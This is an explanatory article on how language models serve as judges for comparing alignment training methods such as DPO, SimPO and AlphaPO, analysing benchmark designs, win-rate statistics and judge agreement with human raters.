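# Language models as judges of alignment training methods

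## How does a language model judge a training method?

A large language model is first trained to predict text. It can continue almost any passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may be another question or a bad answer. Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage most papers call alignment, to make it more likely to give the answers people want. Researchers have proposed many methods for this stage, and anyone who proposes another has to show that it beats the existing ones.

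To compare two models, people can read answers from both and pick the better one. It is cheaper, and now routine, to have a strong language model pick instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and studied it systematically. The model that picks is the judge, and its decision on one pair of answers is a verdict.

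Zheng and colleagues had a reason besides cost to use language models as judges. Scores on conventional benchmarks, which mostly consist of questions with short fixed answers, did not distinguish aligned chat models from the base models they were built from, although users strongly preferred the aligned ones. Open-ended requests have no answer key, and older metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text work poorly for them.

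### The methods under comparison

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to assign a higher probability to each answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). SFT only imitates examples, so it cannot use the information that one answer is worse than another.

Preference data supply that information. Each item holds a prompt x, a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes the older way to use such data, which has two further stages. First, developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for winners than for losers. Then a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly PPO (proximal policy optimisation), has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model and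 makes high-scoring answers more probable. PPO maximises the expected reward minus a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the SFT model. The penalty is β times the distance between the two models' answer probabilities.

Reward models usually rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a score s and sets

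P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two competitors with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A competitor whose score is 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose score is 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training uses this formula to compare answers, and benchmarks use it to rank whole models.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) removes the separate reward model. The PPO objective has an exact solution on paper, and from that solution one can write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives a loss that ordinary training can minimise directly on the pairs:

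DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Each ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. Before the first step both ratios equal 1, so every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner's ratio rises relative to the loser's. With a small β, the model can move far from the frozen copy before the loss flattens out.

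Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had two complaints about this. The frozen copy costs memory and time. And the ratio is a poor guide to what the model will write: among training pairs that DPO had put in the right order, the winner still had a lower average log-probability per token than the loser in almost half. Their method, simple preference optimisation, works on that average itself:

SimPO loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

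|y| is the answer's length in tokens. An answer's log-probability is a sum with one negative term per token, so long answers get low totals regardless of quality, and dividing by length corrects for that. The constant γ is the margin by which the winning answer's score has to exceed the losing answer's.

The worked example below uses a later variant of SimPO, introduced by Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaPO*. It keeps SimPO's length division and margin but changes the function that converts probability into reward. The reward is β(1 − p^(−α))/α, where p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. As α approaches 0, this becomes SimPO's logarithmic reward. The paper claims that a small positive α works better.

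### One comparison, step by step

In a comparison of AlphaPO with SimPO, for example, both methods start with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters. This model writes five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection. A small reward model, PairRM, scores the answers, and the top one becomes y_w and the bottom one y_l. No person has expressed a preference about these particular answers. Each method then trains its own copy of the starting model for one pass over the pairs, with settings tuned for that method.

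Next, the two trained models answer the 805 prompts of a benchmark called AlpacaEval 2, such as a request for toys that encourage imaginative play. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo has already answered the same prompts, and its answers are the baseline. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives each prompt with a trained model's answer and the baseline answer in random order, and returns the probability that the trained model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, times 100. A model that gave the same answers as the baseline would score 50.

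SimPO's model had a 36.9% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, and AlphaPO's had 41.0%. The judge never compared the two models' answers with each other and had no information about how they were trained. The researchers conclude from the win rates that AlphaPO is the better method. That conclusion holds only if the two runs differed in nothing else that matters, including how hard anyone searched for good settings.

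### The benchmarks and the votes they try to predict

Three benchmarks carry most of this literature. Their designs differ enough that a method can look strong on one and ordinary on another.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80, each with a follow-up | 805 | 500 |
| Baseline | none | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
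| Verdict | score from 1 to 10 | probability of a win | five-point preference, both answer orders |
| Result | average score | win rate, raw and length-controlled | win rate |

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench by hand, with ten questions in each of eight categories such as coding, roleplay and mathematics. A judge can compare two MT-Bench answers, but papers on training methods mostly have it grade one answer at a time. The resulting scores differ little between methods. Meng and colleagues applied nine preference-optimisation methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and every average score from the GPT-4 Turbo judge fell between 6.7 and 7.0, including the original model's. They attributed the small differences to chance, because the benchmark has so few questions and the judge sees only one answer.

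The AlpacaEval 2 prompts come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which combined five public test sets to resemble real requests to a demonstration chatbot. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length-controlled rate because judges tend to favour long answers.

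Arena-Hard is meant to test models on difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from real users, sorted them into some 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, each prompt showed. They discarded prompts with fewer than six and took two from each of 250 good topics, for a total of 500. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale. It repeats this with the order of the answers swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

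A Bradley-Terry fit turns these judgments into a ranking. The fit adds little here because every model is compared only with the baseline. A model's score is the logarithm of its odds of beating the baseline, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by win rate. The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which means resampling the comparisons at random many times and measuring how much the win rate varies.

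Fitting Bradley-Terry scores is more complicated on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people judge the answers. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes with one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and sees the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Hundreds of pairings occur, some far more often than others, because the site favours close matches, where a vote is most informative. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fit one Bradley-Terry score per model to all the votes at once and give votes on rare pairings more weight to compensate. The site earlier used Elo ratings, known from chess, but switched because Bradley-Terry scores are better suited to statistical estimation.

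The leaderboard's scores still look like chess ratings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, so a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning a vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had gathered more than 3 million votes by April 2025.

Designers of automatic benchmarks try to predict these votes. Those behind AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard advertise how closely their rankings of models match the Arena's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" because internet users may also focus more on surface features than on facts.

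Method papers from 2025 still use AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard but have begun to change the judge. Gupta and colleagues evaluated AlphaPO on both benchmarks and kept GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, as the AlpacaEval 2 judge. In October 2025, Tang and Feng used the newer GPT-4.1-mini as a judge on both benchmarks and GPT-5-mini as a second judge on Arena-Hard. Neither paper uses MT-Bench. Changing the judge makes old scores hard to reuse. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, with no extra training, has a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 38.1% in the SimPO paper and 31.8% in Tang and Feng's.

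### Why researchers do not simply ask people

Researchers use language models as judges mainly because they are cheaper than people. AlpacaEval's documentation lists a price of $300 for 1,000 human judgments from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and roughly $4 to $15 for the same number from judges built on GPT-4. The human judgments took about ten hours of work, while the benchmark's original GPT-4 judge took 24 minutes. Li and colleagues estimated that fully evaluating one model cost $20 on Arena-Hard and $10 on either AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench, at 2024 prices.

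The main results of the SimPO paper cover forty models, ten in each of four setups. Collecting one human vote on every AlpacaEval 2 prompt for each model would have cost about $9,700, compared with about $400 for the language model judge. Neither figure includes the trial runs needed to find good settings. Live votes on Chatbot Arena would also cost too much at that scale for everyday development.

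Judges can also give written reasons for a verdict, which Zheng and colleagues count as a second advantage. The AlpacaEval documentation recommends the benchmark for quick, repeated checks during development but advises against using it for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

### Reading a results table

Gupta and colleagues trained models with DPO, SimPO and AlphaPO in four setups. The setups differ in the starting model and in the reward model used to choose the preferred and rejected responses, which was either PairRM or the stronger ArmoRM.

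| Setup | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PairRM | DPO | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| | SimPO | 29.7 | 31.1 | 21.5 |
| | AlphaPO | 33.0 | 34.1 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | DPO | 39.2 | 36.8 | 34.1 |
| | SimPO | 42.1 | 36.9 | 32.8 |
| | AlphaPO | 45.4 | 41.0 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | DPO | 47.2 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| | SimPO | 51.7 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
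| | AlphaPO | 53.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | DPO | 67.8 | 65.8 | 60.7 |
| | SimPO | 73.7 | 67.4 | 59.0 |
| | AlphaPO | 74.1 | 65.9 | 57.7 |

(One entry needs a note. For DPO on Llama-3 with ArmoRM, the paper's appendix prints an Arena-Hard win rate of 33.4 with an interval from 35.5 to 38.0, which does not contain it. The main results give 35.5, so the win rate and the lower bound have probably changed places.)

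The abstract reports a relative improvement over SimPO of about 7% to 10% for the Mistral and Llama models. In percentage points the length-controlled lead is 3.3 on each of them with PairRM data. Whether 3.3 points is a lot depends on how far a win rate would move if the benchmark had happened to contain different prompts of the same kind. The standard error measures this. If each verdict is a plain win or loss and the true win rate is p, then over n prompts

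standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Near p = 0.5, the formula gives 1.8 points for 805 prompts and 2.2 points for 500. It gives slightly too high a value for AlpacaEval 2, whose verdicts are probabilities and so vary less than wins and losses. Gupta and colleagues report values between 1.25 and 1.47 for AlpacaEval 2. Their Arena-Hard intervals are also narrower than the formula implies, probably because the bootstrap counts 1,000 graded judgments when there are only 500 separate prompts.

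On AlpacaEval 2, AlphaPO leads SimPO by 3.0 to 4.1 points in the two PairRM setups, but the differences in the ArmoRM setups are all under 1.8 points. With Llama-3, AlphaPO leads by 1.1 points on raw win rate and 1.4 on length-controlled win rate. With Gemma, it trails by 1.5 points on raw win rate and leads by 0.4 on length-controlled win rate. On Arena-Hard, every gap between the two methods is under 2.2 points.

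AlphaPO leads DPO by 5.8 to 11.1 points in length-controlled win rate in every setup. Its lead in raw win rate is 12.0 points on Mistral, 4.1 and 2.0 on Llama-3, and close to zero on Gemma. On Arena-Hard, AlphaPO is 6.9 points ahead of DPO on Mistral, level with it on Llama-3, and 3.0 points behind it on Gemma.

One standard error is a lenient threshold, however. Both scores in a comparison carry an error, so the gap between them is less certain than either score. If the two errors were independent, the gap would need to reach about 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, or 6.2 on Arena-Hard, to be significant at the usual 95% level. None of AlphaPO's leads over SimPO is that large, but all four of its length-controlled leads over DPO are, as are its raw and Arena-Hard leads over DPO on Mistral. The true threshold is somewhat lower, since both models answered the same prompts and part of the error cancels,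 but calculating how much lower requires the individual verdicts. The formula also strictly applies only to the raw win rate. Length-controlled win rates come from a regression, and Tang and Feng report much smaller errors for them, mostly 0.2 to 0.4 points.

None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. The SimPO paper allows a rough check, because Meng and colleagues had already trained SimPO on the same Mistral and Llama-3 models with the same PairRM recipe. Their length-controlled scores were 32.1 on Mistral and 44.7 on Llama-3, and their raw scores were 34.8 and 40.5. Gupta and colleagues' own SimPO runs scored 2.4 to 3.7 points lower. AlphaPO's length-controlled lead over the original SimPO scores shrinks to 0.9 points on Mistral and 0.7 on Llama-3, and its raw win rate is 0.7 points lower on Mistral and 0.5 higher on Llama-3. The comparison isn't controlled,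 since each team generated its own training answers, but the two teams' SimPO scores differed by almost as much as Gupta and colleagues' AlphaPO and SimPO scores did.

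## How often do judges agree with human raters?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%). Both figures exclude ties, and fall to 66% and 63% when ties are included. Model judges have become much better at some tasks since then, but their agreement with these experts has hardly changed.

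### The MT-Bench study

Six models answered the MT-Bench questions and their follow-ups. They ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for every 20 questions. The raters compared answers from two unnamed models at a time and chose the better answer or a tie, with instructions to use ties sparingly. They cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed with the order.

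Agreement here means the probability that two raters, drawn at random, give the same vote on a randomly drawn question. The results for the opening questions were:

| | Ties included | Ties removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Two experts | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an expert | 66% | 85% |
| An expert and the majority of experts | 81% | 90% |

Removing ties discards 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the experts, including the pairs on which GPT-4 reversed its verdict. The 85% agreement rate therefore covers only cases where both GPT-4 and the expert picked a winner.

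GPT-4's small lead over the experts comes partly from how agreement is calculated. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%). A judge can therefore beat the average pair of people just by siding with the majority. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues also calculated how often an expert agrees with the majority, which is the most any judge could achieve. GPT-4 was 15 points below that rate with ties included and 5 points below it with them excluded. An outside judge could hardly reach that rate, though, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority.

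Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were. With ties removed, it rose from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. Comparisons of training methods include fewer pairs that are this easy to judge. The AlphaPO and SimPO models, for example, each won around 40% of their contests with GPT-4 Turbo, so the 85% average probably overstates how often a judge would agree with human raters in that setting.

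### Correcting for chance

Two raters who guess will still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a judge and a person compare the same 200 pairs of answers, and each picks A 100 times and B 100 times. By chance, they would agree on about 100 pairs. If they agree on 170, or 85%, that is 70 of the 100 possible agreements beyond chance, so kappa is 0.70.

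*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, uses a yes-or-no label. Its judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). GPT-5.4, tested as an alternative judge, agreed with the annotators 81.1% of the time (kappa 0.60).

Kappa can also be low when agreement is high. If both raters pick A 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a paper on how users informally test models, notes this effect in comparisons where one model wins on most samples. Kappas from benchmarks with different mixes of labels are therefore hard to compare.

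### Twenty-one judges in 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges compared 2,391 pairs of answers that human experts had labelled. Raw agreement with the experts was 79% to 85%, while kappa was 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement seriously overstates how well judges discriminate.

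The paper's 85% agreement goes with a kappa of about 0.5, rather than the 0.70 in the example above, because its raw agreement excludes every pair that the human labelled a tie and its kappa includes those pairs. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third, as one would expect with three balanced labels, but 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. At that chance level, a kappa of 0.48 would require raw agreement of about 65%, which is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

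Claude Opus 4.6 has 84.8% raw agreement, which excludes ties, and a kappa of 0.489, a difference of 36 points. If chance agreement is one third, its agreement with ties included must be about 66%. Including ties therefore accounts for 19 of the 36 points, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17. Ties would lower agreement by about 19 points if roughly a quarter of the human labels were ties and the judge seldom matched them.

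Two other results fit this explanation. RewardBench, the study's largest benchmark, consists of pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, so its human labels include no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro has 95.6% raw agreement there and a kappa of 0.898, close to the 0.91 that the two-label calculation gives. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested nine ways of reducing bias on five judge models and got at best 71.0% agreement, with a kappa of 0.549. Those two numbers imply a chance level of 36%, which is about right for three labels.

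A kappa of 0.5 is close to the level of agreement between human experts. With the same chance level, the experts' 63% agreement with each other in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. The 21 judges fall on both sides of that value, so they predict one expert's vote about as well as another expert would. Many of the votes they miss are ties, which matter for comparing training methods because two models fine-tuned from the same starting point will often write answers of nearly equal quality.

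### When the correct answer is known

On MT-Bench, the judges agree with human raters to almost the same degree. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), GPT-4.1 (2025) and GPT-5.4 (2026) have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. Either judges have stopped improving, or the human labels are too inconsistent to show the improvement. A benchmark with known correct answers can help determine which.

Zheng and colleagues had already found that judges struggle to assess correctness. They gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could sometimes solve the same problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. When the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand, failures fell to 3 in 20.

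Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a larger test of this ability. They took difficult questions with checkable answers from existing datasets and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, a judge cannot rely on differences in style between models or favour its own answer over another model's. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Judges saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors. As a judge, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

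The judges that look alike on MT-Bench differ widely on JudgeBench, as these results from Norman and colleagues show:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |
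| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, ranks fifth of 21 judges for agreement with the MT-Bench experts but twentieth on JudgeBench. Someone who chose a judge by that agreement could pick one that misses a third of the errors on hard questions.

Norman and colleagues used one prompt throughout and disabled or limited the models' reasoning, so GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use. They also measured accuracy from a single judgment per pair, which is an easier test than Tan and colleagues' two-order rule. GPT-4o is at a disadvantage because the pairs use questions that it found hard. Still, the best judges of early 2026 clearly detect errors far better than GPT-4o does, a difference that barely shows up in MT-Bench results.

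That progress helps with only some of the prompts in a typical comparison of training methods. JudgeBench consists of exam questions, logic puzzles and programming problems. Other prompts have no answer key, such as the request in AlpacaEval 2 for toys that encourage imaginative play. A judge that scores 96% on JudgeBench may or may not agree with users about which response to such a prompt is better.

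### Unanimous judges and Arena voters

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, in which people pick the response they prefer. GPT-4 agreed with the votes 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included.

On 30 September 2026 Arena, the company that runs the site, published an analysis called *Self-Preference of AI Judges*. Han and Kim (2026) report in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* that the company had twelve models judge 1,460 English battles from 2026, each consisting of one prompt, two answers and a vote. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

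This agreement rate is surprisingly low, since unanimous verdicts should be the easy cases and a coin flip would match the voter half the time. Part of the fall since 2023 is probably due to the models being compared. Agreement drops when two models are close in quality, and few of today's leading models are as far apart as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B were.

The unanimous judges' 61% agreement with voters could reflect mistakes by the judges, the voters, or both. Suppose every battle has one better answer, and voters' mistakes are unrelated to the judges' mistakes. If voters never erred, the judges would be right in 61% of battles. If voters picked the better answer 80% of the time, the judges would have to be right in 68% of battles for the same agreement. If voters picked it only 61% of the time, the judges could be right every time. One vote per battle is not enough to tell these cases apart.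 Han and Kim, whose five judges had a median kappa of just 0.22 with single Arena votes, similarly note that when a voter prefers the answer most readers would consider worse, all competent judges disagree with the vote.

### What a human label is worth

Arena votes have the clear advantage that the voter wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted, but nobody checks whether the voter read both answers carefully or verified any facts. The MT-Bench experts worked under better conditions. They could skip up to five questions if unsure, and they could consult a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that rankings based on the MT-Bench votes were notably more robust to the removal of a few votes than Arena rankings, and suggests that the expert annotators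 and carefully constructed prompts are the likely reason.

Researchers can also combine several opinions on each item, which cancels some individual mistakes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on chatbot responses to users who show signs of psychosis. The kappas were 0.56 for Kimi, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.75 for Gemini. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Agreement varied much more between criteria than between judges, from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral". Presumably it is easier to see that a response contains no referral than to decide whether it embellishes something. An overall verdict on which answer is "better" mixes easy and hard criteria like these.

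Combining opinions into one label hides disagreement that may be legitimate. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated how answers differ on each quality from how much each quality matters, which an overall verdict merges. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. On one pair, about a home workout, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the better answer because they weighed the same differences differently. All 19 rated answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight rated answer A more insightful.

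People showed the same pattern in a small test. Seven raters judged 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. On average, two raters chose the same overall winner 57.6% of the time but agreed on 92.8% of the attribute comparisons. Cao and colleagues selected these pairs for being contentious, so the 57.6% is weak evidence about ordinary prompts. Some disagreements also involve mistakes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and at least one of them must be wrong in many of the remaining cases. For the workout question, though, neither side seems wrong. A higher agreement score on such a pair would show only that the judge's priorities resemble those of the people who labeled it.

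### Could the human rater be wrong?

Tan and colleagues argue that crowd raters are a poor standard for difficult questions. In their view, a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. Raters under time pressure cannot always check a proof or a program, and may choose a wrong answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible. When they do, a judge that spots the error will get a lower agreement score.

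When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is weak evidence that the experts' original votes were wrong, because they saw an argument for one side only and nobody challenged the votes that matched GPT-4's verdict. A fluent case for the other answer might have changed some of those votes too.

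*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined the claim that judges outperform people on the items people dispute most. It used three collections of software engineering material, with three to nine human ratings per item. Earlier studies had compared the judge with the median of all the ratings but compared people with each other one by one. This favours the judge because a median is less erratic than a single rating. The paper instead compared each person with the median of the remaining raters. Measured this way, the best judge from each of the earlier studies scored below the human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

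On contested items alone, a judge could still appear to outperform human raters because of how those items are selected. An item counts as contested when its raters disagree, so their agreement on it is bound to be low. The judge's ratings aren't used in the selection, so its agreement score isn't lowered in the same way. To test whether this was enough to explain the judge's advantage, He and colleagues put one human rater at a time in the judge's place and used only the remaining raters to pick the contested items. When rating how well contested code summaries covered the code, the human stand-in showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo, so the advantage was not evidence that the model had better judgment.

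Human error is a good explanation for disagreement between judges and people where someone can check the answer. The JudgeBench results make it quite believable that Claude Opus 4.6 catches mistakes in mathematics that a hurried voter misses. Human error is a much worse explanation for open-ended requests, where the training method is supposed to produce answers that people like, so their opinion is what should be measured. Blaming human error also undermines the usual case for using judges, which is that they agree with people. A researcher who cites 85% agreement as proof that a judge works cannot then dismiss the other 15% as human mistakes without independent evidence, such as an answer key or more human votes on the same pairs.

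## Do judges rank training methods as people would?

A judge that agrees with people on two verdicts out of three can still rank training methods correctly. A win rate averages hundreds of verdicts, and mistakes mostly cancel if they hurt both methods equally often. Agreement on individual verdicts is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge ranks methods. The most direct check is to have people and judges rank the same methods, which two papers from 2023 did on a small scale.

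### AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm, where the 805 AlpacaEval prompts originated, as a cheap simulator for research on preference data. Researchers would develop a method using preferences from language models and switch to human preferences only at the end. This approach works only if the simulator ranks methods as people do.

Every method started from Meta's LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. The resulting model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowd workers and the simulator each labelled the pairs. The simulator was a pool of 13 annotators made from OpenAI models with varied prompts. For training, it flipped a quarter of its labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. The team then used the methods to train models on each set of labels. The simulator, without the flips, judged the models trained on simulated labels, and crowd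 workers judged those trained on human labels. Both compared the models' answers with those of OpenAI's older Davinci003 model.

Three of the methods are simpler than PPO. Best-of-1024 draws 1,024 answers from the SFT model and returns the one a reward model scores highest. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers selected this way. Binary FeedME continues SFT on the winning answer of each pair.

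| Model | Win rate, simulator | Win rate, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (not trained by the team) | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT (not trained by the team) | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 (not trained by the team) | 24.4 | 32.5 |
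| LLaMA 7B (not trained by the team) | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that the team did not train. Spearman's rho depends on d, the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

With ten models and two swaps of neighbours, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.98. With six models and one swap, ρ is 0.94. The second figure is the relevant one for training methods, but it is based on very little data. Two of the six models used only SFT. The other four were in the same order in both rankings, which would happen by chance one time in 24. DPO is missing because the paper gives no human win rate for it. In simulation, DPO tied with PPO at 46.8%.

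In one of the two swaps, people ranked the SFT model trained on 10,000 examples above the one trained on 52,000, and the simulator ranked them the other way round. In the other, people put PPO 2.2 points ahead of ChatGPT, while the simulator put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues do not consider either a major mistake, because they would not expect more SFT data to do much harm or a 7B model to beat ChatGPT by much. They may be right, but accepting their argument means discounting the human votes that were supposed to test the simulator.

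The design also tests simulated training and simulated judging together. People judged a PPO model trained on human labels, while the simulator judged one trained on simulated labels. This comparison doesn't show whether people would agree with a judge's verdict on the same model, which is what researchers presenting a method usually need to know.

AlpacaFarm has one result of that kind, and it is much less encouraging. When crowd workers judged the best PPO model trained on the simulator's labels, it won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the SFT model it started from. The simulator's win rates were 46.8% for PPO and 36.7% for the SFT model. If the 46.8% is for the same PPO model, as it appears to be, PPO training raised the win rate by about ten points under the simulator's judgments but did not raise it under people's.

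A simpler simulator also got the order of methods wrong. When Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt both to label the training data and to judge the results, best-of-1024 came out far ahead of PPO, contrary to the human results. This happened even though the prompt agreed with people more often than the pool did. The researchers suspect that inconsistency in human labels degrades the reward model, so a method that optimizes hard for its score eventually gets worse. The single prompt's labels were too consistent to reproduce this effect. The wrong ranking therefore probably came from the training labels rather than the judging.

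### The human study in the DPO paper

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, includes a smaller study that separates judging from training by having people and GPT-4 compare summaries of Reddit posts from the same trained models. Each comparison set one of three models against PPO at temperature 0. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its tokens, and 0 was PPO's best setting. One of the three models was PPO at temperature 1, which the researchers included as a deliberately weak competitor.

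GPT-4 judged summaries with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important information. The concise prompt also asked which was more concise, because GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when given the simple prompt.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
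| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

People preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of 272 judgments. The standard error is 3 points, so this result is unlikely to be luck. GPT-4 preferred DPO with the concise prompt and PPO with the simple one, but with so few pairs, neither win rate is far enough from 50% to establish which method it prefers.

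If we count the opponent as a fourth model with a score of 50%, GPT-4 with the simple prompt ranks the models almost as people do, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.8. Both put SFT third and high-temperature PPO last, but GPT-4 swaps DPO and PPO, the two methods the paper was written to compare.

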